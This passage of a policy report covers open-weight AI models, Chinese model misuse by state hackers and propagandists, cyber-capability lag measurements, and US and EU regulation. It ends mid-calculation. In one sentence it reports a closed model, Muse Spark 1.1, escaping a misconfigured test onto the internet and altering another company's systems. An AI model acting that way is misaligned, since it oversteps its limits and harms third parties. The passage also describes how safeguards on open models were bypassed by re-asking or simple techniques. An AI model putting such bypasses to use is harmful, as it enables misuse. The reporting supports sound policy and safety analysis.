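Evidence of actual use is much stronger for CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that the security company Recorded Future links to Russian military intelligence. In 2024, Recorded Future found signs that CopyCop was writing its articles with OpenAI's models. By September 2025, the company was reporting that the network was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers instead, and had set up at least 200 new sites that year.

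CopyCop had a substitute for open models, since it had already been using OpenAI's. But open weights gave it a model that no company could monitor or take away. Meta's release mattered less, because models from Mistral or Alibaba could have written the same articles. The number of websites is also weak evidence of how many people read or believed them.

The Chinese army has shown interest in similar work. McFaul and Bresnick cite a request for a DeepSeek model to use in "psychological attack" and propaganda systems, and CSET concludes from earlier notices that the army seems ready to use deepfakes more systematically. Both findings concern what the army wants, whereas CopyCop had already published its articles online.

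Russian hackers have used a Chinese open model in an attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for the computers it infected. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers reached Qwen through the online service of Hugging Face, an American company. They could have used many other models or written the commands in advance, as hackers have long done. The case does not show that they achieved more by using an open model.

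In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the US House's select committee on China, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee relies on public reports for this and uses the case to argue against American dependence on Chinese models.

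The software around the model may have mattered as much as the model itself. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says much of the danger lies in such software, which lets a model act on its own. An attacker who has it can replace one model with another, so withdrawing a single DeepSeek release would probably have changed little.

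Public reports mostly show Iran using closed models. In January 2025, Google reported that Iranian government-backed hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini chatbot among the state groups it had identified. If they had switched to running Qwen, an open model, on their own servers, Google could have seen that they had stopped using Gemini but not what they were doing with Qwen.

### How far open models trail in hacking

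Whether future releases help attackers more than these did depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI calculates the lag by testing an open model, finding the earlier closed model that performed about equally well, and counting the months between their release dates.

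AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight usually need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at every task. The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole company network. In the one AISI describes, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

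| Open model (2026) | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | $46 and $85 per attempt |

The costs per task are based on the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. But an attempt with V4-Pro cost only $1.19, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

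AISI has more confidence in the results from the short tasks, because it has many short tasks and only a few simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-protected bank. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Their safeguards took little work to get past. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again a few times was enough.

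CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. But AISI warned that its own estimate might not last, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026 that no open model had yet matched. The next big Chinese release, Kimi K3, seemed to justify the warning. CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

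Zhipu then narrowed the gap with GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells the closed competitor. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer lag for the same model. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well on AISI's simulated networks as a closed model from June. So the lag AISI measured in July has roughly held, even though closed models improved greatly in between.

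Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. This weakness makes little difference to a government with skilled hackers, which could retrain the model to remove the safeguards anyway.

A release like GLM-5.3 probably helps Iran and North Korea more than it helps China, because neither has a laboratory as good as China's. They may also use closed American models through false accounts, but the provider can detect those accounts and close them. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Iran and North Korea could therefore still use open models if the United States stopped releasing its own.

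Defenders can use the same models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and GLM-5.2 had already helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to some defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. How much this improved security depends on how many of the flaws had been fixed by September.

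### Open models in democratic armed forces

Meta's licence forbade military use. The Chinese researchers ignored the ban, but the American military followed it because it abides by contracts. In November 2024, days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it extended this permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The next year it added more allies, including France, Germany and Japan. Until Meta made these exceptions, the ban had put the armies of friendly countries at a disadvantage without hindering the Chinese army.

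Permission to use open models does not show that armed forces use them, however, and most public information about their use by democratic armed forces comes from suppliers' announcements. Scale AI, an American contractor, launched Defense Llama in November 2024, a version of Llama 3 for planning operations and analysing intelligence inside secure government systems. Palantir, whose software the American military uses widely, announced with Nvidia in October 2025 that it would build Nvidia's open Nemotron models into its products. In November 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss was being tested for use on sensitive military computers. Only the gpt-oss tests show what the armed forces themselves were doing, and they may not lead to adoption.

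*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the American think tank CSIS, explains why a defence ministry might want open models. The ministry can run them on its own isolated machines without vetting an outside provider. It can train them on secret data, or for purposes too specialised to interest a commercial laboratory. More companies can compete for its contracts, because they don't have to build a model first. Private firms' success in winning the Chinese army's DeepSeek contracts suggests that this last benefit is real and not limited to democracies.

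CSIS puts most weight on maintenance. A military system may stay in service for decades, and its model will need retraining as conditions change. If the model is closed, only the original supplier can retrain it, so the supplier can charge a high price. The American military has had this problem with aircraft whose manufacturers kept the technical data and therefore the repair work. When choosing a new assault aircraft, the US Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open design. With open weights, any qualified contractor could take over the retraining.

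These arguments are plausible, but CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and does not estimate the savings. It also recommended that the Pentagon start recording where it uses open models, which suggests that the Pentagon did not know this in 2024.

The American military also has good substitutes for open models. In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies, so a sufficiently important customer can get a closed model that runs without the public internet. Open models probably matter more to the armed forces of smaller democracies, which have less power to obtain such an arrangement. They also matter for equipment that must keep working when its connection fails. Chinese military researchers value DeepSeek for the same reason, since a drone with a model on board can still use it when an enemy jams the link to a distant server.

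### Whose use becomes public

Most of the military cases come from China, but this doesn't mean that China's army uses open models more than other armies do. The army advertises many of its purchases online, and its researchers publish in ordinary journals. Analysts in Washington have read thousands of these documents because Congress and the Pentagon want to know about China. Russia, Iran and North Korea publish fewer such documents, and fewer people in Washington would be interested in similar research on India or Saudi Arabia. Even for China, the purchase notices leave out anything too secret to advertise, which may include the most important purchases.

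American open models may also be more common in the Chinese army than they appear. Many of the notices require Chinese technology, so suppliers have a reason to stress that their products are Chinese, and "DeepSeek-70B" is easier to offer than Llama. Researchers who want money or promotion may likewise mention DeepSeek because it is fashionable and politically welcome.

Reports by AI companies are biased in the opposite direction, toward closed models. OpenAI and Google can see what people do with ChatGPT and Gemini, so their reports describe many hackers and propagandists who used those services. Developers can't see what people do with an open model on a private server. Investigators found CopyCop because it publishes its work, and they learned that APT28 used Qwen because Ukrainians examined the malware. An intelligence agency that uses an open model to translate intercepted phone calls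 leaves no similar evidence for outsiders to find.

Democracies also hide their military use of open models, but their suppliers want customers and investors to hear about it. The American record therefore contains many product launches, while the Chinese record contains many requests for products. Neither contains much about what soldiers do with the models afterwards. Counting cases would make China look like the more eager buyer and the United States like the better-equipped seller, whether or not that is true. A published count of the open models in American military systems, like the one CSIS suggested, would correct at least one side of this comparison and need not reveal any operation.

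## American policy on open releases

The American government has considered restricting open-weight models several times but has so far left American developers free to publish them. In 2024 officials worried that American weights might help China, but by late 2026 their concern was what to do about Chinese weights inside American companies. Export controls, Washington's usual tool, stop technology from leaving the country, so they are much less useful against free files coming in.

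### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had requested the year before. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the agency looked at marginal risk, the risk that open models add to existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act only if the risks crossed them. The report imposed no requirements on developers. The weakness of this approach is that much of the evidence about a model arrives after its release, when nobody can recall the copies, so monitoring mostly helps with decisions about later models.

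The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mainly about chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. The rule exempted published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so every strong open release, including Chinese ones, could have reduced the number of models the rule covered.

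*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption for published weights left most open-source development outside the controls. But requiring a licence after publication would have had little point, since it cannot keep a public file from China. Oddly, the exemption also let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights the rule was meant to guard. Just Security argued that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that officials should assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release.

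The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It objected to the paperwork and to treating friendly countries as second-class customers. The withdrawal removed the new licence requirement for closed weights but did not affect open weights.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan moved American policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. It called for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values", but did not explain how a model would keep those values after a foreign user had retrained it. The plan argued that start-ups could use open models without depending on one provider, organisations could keep sensitive data in-house, and academics needed them for research. It also saw strategic value in open models because they might become global standards. The plan left the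 decision to publish with the developer. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

### The accusations against Moonshot

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made two accusations against the company on social media. The first, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*, was that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The second was that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Uren (2026)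 in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

Neither charge is about openness, since the United States would have had the same complaint if Moonshot had built K3 with the same chips and distillation but kept the weights private. The two charges also call for different remedies, because the government controls chips, while the companies that sell access to closed models are the ones that can see and block distillation.

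Several people with no obvious reason to defend Moonshot doubted that distillation explained K3. Dean Ball, who runs a strategy team at OpenAI, said the model's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". Nathan Lambert, the American researcher behind one of the download counts, thinks people overstate distillation's effect and that it matters less as training methods change. The dates partly support them. If Kratsios meant Fable 5, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to it before unveiling K3, because the June export order took it offline for a time. That is long enough to collect answers for a last stage of training, but hardly long enough to account for a whole model. Moonshot could have distilled older American models for much longer.

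Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered that the United States should embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, so he has a commercial interest in the debate, as the closed laboratories do. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration who says that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei has said Anthropic never advocated such a ban.

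Uren wrote on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had listed none of them over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou 2026). The administration had delayed such listings before. In 2025 an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on security grounds, but the administration held off because it was wary of a quarrel with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan 2026) relays this from Reuters.

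A listing would probably do less to open models than the threats implied. It requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell to the named company. Zhipu's case suggests that Americans can still use a listed company's models, although SiliconANGLE describes a listing as effectively banning American companies from doing so without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but Hugging Face still used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, in a compressed version that Nvidia had published. To stop Americans from using a Chinese model, Washington would need a power over imports, such as the one it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky.

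### Who signed the letter of 24 July

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out the day after the threats. It had more than 230 signatories within a week, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights. The signatories in the August version included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had not signed.

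Many signatories, such as DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest and Spotify, are customers rather than developers. A few, such as Mistral, SAP and Siemens, are European. No major Chinese model developer signed. CrowdStrike did, although it had published the experiment in which DeepSeek's code got worse when a request mentioned Tibet. Palantir, which sells to the American military, also signed.

Such a broad group could agree partly because the letter never mentions China. A company could sign because it wants to publish American weights or because it wants to keep using Chinese ones, and readers cannot tell which from the text. Microsoft and the other signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies of a published model,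 and that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

Amodei disagrees with the signatories less than Anthropic's absence from the list suggests. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he wants the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Opponents of restriction could accept such tests in principle and still worry about who runs them and how long they take, because waiting months for approval would hurt a small company more than it would hurt Anthropic.

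### The testing framework leaves open models out

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials had to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and that the order rules out any compulsory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

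The framework that followed in August exempted open models, which the order itself had not done. The White House showed the framework to AI companies but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*, so outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies only to closed models that are among the most advanced and could endanger national security. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it also specifies that it does not restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, adds that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

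The exemption makes little practical difference for Chinese models, because a voluntary arrangement depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and Moonshot has little reason to seek it. CAISI tests the main Chinese releases anyway, after they come out. The exemption matters more for American models, and Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University gives the clearest example in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy 2026). An outside testing company set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it absurd that this plan should excuse the newer model from the government's tests.

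Thirty days of testing before release matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can switch off a model once its weights are published. A provider that discovers a danger in a closed model after release can still switch it off, as Anthropic did in June.

MacCarthy answers the objection that testing open models is futile because users can remove the safeguards. He says people can also bypass the safeguards of closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them. That reply is weak because a closed provider can see who is doing this and close their accounts. Commey's finding that even removable safeguards deter casual misuse is a better answer. Tests can also show that a model is too dangerous to publish at all, or that its developer should remove some knowledge first, as Moonshot did with hacking data for K3.1 Pro.

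MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He writes that the campaign opposed a plan to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and that it "overshot its mark" by also winning American open models an exemption from testing. The White House presented the framework eleven days after the open letter, which is consistent with his account but does not prove it.

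### What the government had adopted by December 2026

The clearest American prohibition on Chinese models applies only to government work. The 2026 defence act, signed into law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove certain foreign AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Legal summaries differ on which AI this includes. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the ban as covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, with waivers for purposes such as scientific research. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines "covered artificial intelligence" more narrowly, as AI from DeepSeek, its parent fund High Flyer and their associates. A separate, wider category covers companies from those four countries or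 on certain American blacklists.

The law firm Freshfields points out that even the narrow category covers AI that High Flyer merely supported or indirectly owns 20% of, as well as successor systems. Another section of the act bars DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

By the time the act was a year old, the strongest Chinese open models came from Moonshot, a developer it does not name. Two proposals from 2026 would close that gap. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's version of the defence act for 2027 has a section that names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, which suggests that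 existing law does not clearly cover all ten. Neither proposal was law by early December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December.

| Measure | Status | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Leaves them out |
| Defence act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | Bars DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' systems |
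| Entity List | Includes Zhipu; no additions over distillation by mid-October 2026 | Restricts sales to the developer, not use of its published weights |
| Commerce Department rule on access to chips | Introduced in November 2026 | May delay the next Chinese models |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill | Would bar Chinese models, and software built on them, from federal agencies |
| Senate section for the 2027 defence act | Proposal | Would bar ten Chinese developers' models and their derivatives from the Pentagon |

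No measure in force stops an ordinary American company from downloading and using Kimi K3.1 Pro. The proposals might still change what such companies do, because a firm that hopes to sell software to the government would have to keep Chinese models out of that software.

The Senate's section would cover "derivative models", which it defines as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would stop a contractor from renaming Qwen and selling it. But it judges models by their ancestry, which is a poor guide to their behaviour. R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity made to remove Beijing's censorship, would presumably be illegal at the Pentagon. So would the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Inkling's status would depend on whether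 its partial training on Kimi K2.5 counts as "substantial". Contractors would also need to know the ancestry of every model they use, which developers often do not disclose.

### Can a government ban a file?

A ban on the general use of Chinese models would be much harder to enforce than a rule for federal agencies. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers in the United States, while criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies.

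MacCarthy thinks this is too pessimistic. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or use a model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. He compares a ban with the laws against child pornography and pirated films, which have not eliminated either but have driven them to places most people avoid. His proposal covers only models that have failed a safety assessment, whoever made them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but also puts responsibility on the firms that provide access. One way to do that would be to hold hosts liable for models they should have refused.

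Hosts could enforce a ban more effectively on large models than on small ones. Few organisations can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so a ban could end most of its commercial use in the United States within weeks. Most downloads, however, are of models that fit on an ordinary computer and need no host once downloaded. The most dangerous open models are currently among the largest, which helps MacCarthy's case, but small models keep improving.

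Hosts would also have trouble recognising what they had to remove, because a fine-tuned copy of a banned model under another name is harder to spot than an exact copy. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

An American ban would hurt foreign attackers less than American companies, though it could hinder some of them. The Russian hackers who used Qwen against Ukraine in 2025 reached it through Hugging Face's online service, so a ban would have made them change their method. But they could have moved to a Chinese host or run a small Qwen model themselves. Like removable safeguards, a ban would stop opportunists but barely affect states. That may be worthwhile against fraud, but it is much less reassuring against biological weapons, where a single determined user could be enough.

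MacCarthy accepts that servers and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real gap, and he thinks cooperation with China is the way to close it. He would require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate. But the bargaining power comes from paying customers, and a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere might not care much about losing the American market.

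### Where export controls still bite

Export controls work better on what developers need to train a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint because, unlike weights, they are physical objects that few companies can make, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

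Chinese companies have got around earlier controls by renting chips in other countries, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this in Thailand. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a new rule. It restricts some advanced computing outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says the rule came as the American government and American laboratories were both clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

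Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until 2027. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual gap of about six months between its major releases to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast, and Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm from a rule they want Washington to relax. Still, these are unusually concrete estimates of what a control might achieve. No threat of an Entity List designation had produced anything similar, since Zhipu kept publishing strong models for almost two years after it was listed.

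Distillation depends on access too, and private companies have done more than the government to limit it. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation in ways that help extract the model's reasoning. It also began to detect bulk extraction and to charge for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. CTB with Zhou Zhou report Anthropic's estimate that these measures cut the reasoning text available for copying by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It warned that distillers would move to less protected American services unless other companies adopted similar defences. David Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models.

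Both kinds of control slow the next Chinese model but do not affect those already published. They would therefore delay new capabilities for North Korean hackers, who rely on other countries' open models, as well as for a Thai ministry or a Californian start-up that builds on Qwen or Kimi. EconoTimes notes that a delay would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to hold on to professional customers. It would also give Chinese developers another reason to train on Huawei's chips, which would weaken the controls in the long run.

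### Restrict Chinese models or compete with them?

The fullest case for acting against Chinese open models is the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. After a seven-month investigation that included requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, the committees concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They compared the models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's cheap Chinese drones. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The government did not restrict new foreign drones until December 2025, when police forces, farmers and power companies already depended on foreign drones.

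The comparison with network equipment explains well why people ignore warnings, but it is less useful for judging how hard it is to switch. According to the committees, replacing a model and its derivatives can take months of work, whereas removing the network equipment took years. The committees also found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. That finding counts against a sudden ban, which would leave those customers without a good substitute. The recommendations therefore begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use and where.

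American companies have since released more open-weight models. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, after the committees had finished their report. Neither model existed when the threats against Moonshot began in July, so a ban would have been more painful then than now.

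Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes a ban on Chinese models at any time, arguing that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It points to electric cars, where tariffs high enough to keep Chinese cars out of the United States have left American buyers with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese makers took over markets in other countries. The comparison fits best on foreign markets, because no American ban would stop Indonesia or Brazil from using Qwen. It fits less well on innovation. A tariff shelters carmakers from competition, but a ban on models would also deprive American developers of free weights that they build on, as the many American derivatives of Qwen show.

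AISI and CAISI have measured serious hacking skills in Chinese open models, so Brookings goes too far when it says that the alleged security threats have little or no evidence behind them. But those skills come with capability, so an equally capable American open model would presumably pose the same danger. The security argument therefore supports testing all powerful open models better than it supports banning the Chinese ones, unless the worry is specific to their origin, such as political slant or hidden flaws.

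In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a condition for the safe harbour that American laboratories want from Congress, which would protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including against distillation. Any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-off, so developers can't plan around the next one. With regular releases, many hosts could compete to offer the same American model, and prices would fall towards the cost of computing.

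Unlike a ban, the proposal addresses the problem that leading developers have little reason to release their models. It would also subject open models to independent tests before release, which the White House framework does not. Its success would depend on how long laboratories could wait before releasing a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the closed frontier on public tests, so an American laboratory that waited a year would offer something worse than what is already free. If it waited only three months, it would lose much of what it earns from the closed version, and might prefer to do without the safe harbour. An early release would also give rivals more than they could get by distillation, which the laboratories want to cooperate against. The bargain would be easier to strike if the November rule worked, because chip controls that slowed Chinese developers would make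 a later American release more competitive.

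## European Union rules for open models, and whether others follow them

The US government's testing framework leaves out even the most capable open models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, excuses many open models from some paperwork but holds the most capable ones to the same duties as closed models. American companies have begun to comply with the part of these rules that outsiders can check most easily, but most Chinese laboratories, which make the best open models, have not.

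### What an open model escapes

The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, which a model meets if it produces text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training a model with one billion parameters takes about that many operations, so nearly every well-known language model qualifies. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

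| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | exempt | required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | exempt | required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | exempt | required |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | required | required |
| A public summary of the training content | required | required |
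| Risk assessment, safety tests, incident reports, cybersecurity | does not apply | required |

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says the exemption exists because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the documents are for. The two duties about training content remain because the weights do not show which books and websites a developer used.

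The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which roughly means models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of open models with systemic risk must still meet the extra duties, since publishing a model's architecture does not stop anyone from using the model to attack a hospital. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, compliance measures are harder to apply after an open release.

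Some of these duties make little sense once anyone can download a model's weights. For example, the developer must keep reducing the model's risks throughout its life and protect it from theft.

The threshold also misses some important models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1, the release that alarmed Washington most, is V3 with some further training, so it was probably below the threshold too. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot trained its much smaller K2 on almost that many.

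Distillation makes the count even less reliable, because developers don't have to include the computation that went into the model they copied from. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but cannot cite its safeguards.

### Which licences count as open-source

The EU's test for open models looks mainly at the licence. Anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines rule out research-only licences and those that require a separate agreement once a user reaches a certain size. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in one respect, because it doesn't require the developer to publish the training code.

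DeepSeek's MIT licence passes this test, but Meta's Llama licences fail it because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Kimi K3's licence probably fails too, since large hosting companies have to negotiate with Moonshot. If so, Moonshot would have to provide the full documentation even if K3 posed no systemic risk.

Developers may sell optional support or extra features and include proportionate safety restrictions. They may also verify who downloads a model, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. An American company that released a model to everyone except Chinese users could therefore lose the exemption.

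### France, Mistral and the bargain of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an open-source exemption that excluded foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. That November, a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Mistral, then months old, had argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

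France lost on the main point, because the final deal in December kept binding rules. But open models gained their exemption from documentation requirements, and the threshold for stricter duties was well above any model Mistral had released. Mistral probably had some influence, given its interests and connections, but Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profit organisations had also campaigned for better treatment of open-source AI.

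Less than three months after the deal, Mistral released its new flagship as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament, who had heard that strict rules would hurt European open source, felt misled.

Mistral may no longer qualify for the exemption. If each of the 4,000 processors that trained Large 4 did 500 trillion useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips, two months of training would total almost exactly 10²⁵ operations.

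### A Munich company sells a version of Kimi K3

Suppose a software company in Munich downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of German contracts and sells the result to law firms. Moonshot remains responsible for K3 itself because, under the guidelines, uploading a model where Europeans can download it places it on the EU market, even if the model is free and the developer is in Beijing. If K3 has systemic risk, as its size suggests, Moonshot should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative in the EU and met every other duty in the table.

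The Munich company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes K3's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company neither knows nor can estimate that figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its fine-tuning takes about

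6 × 104 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

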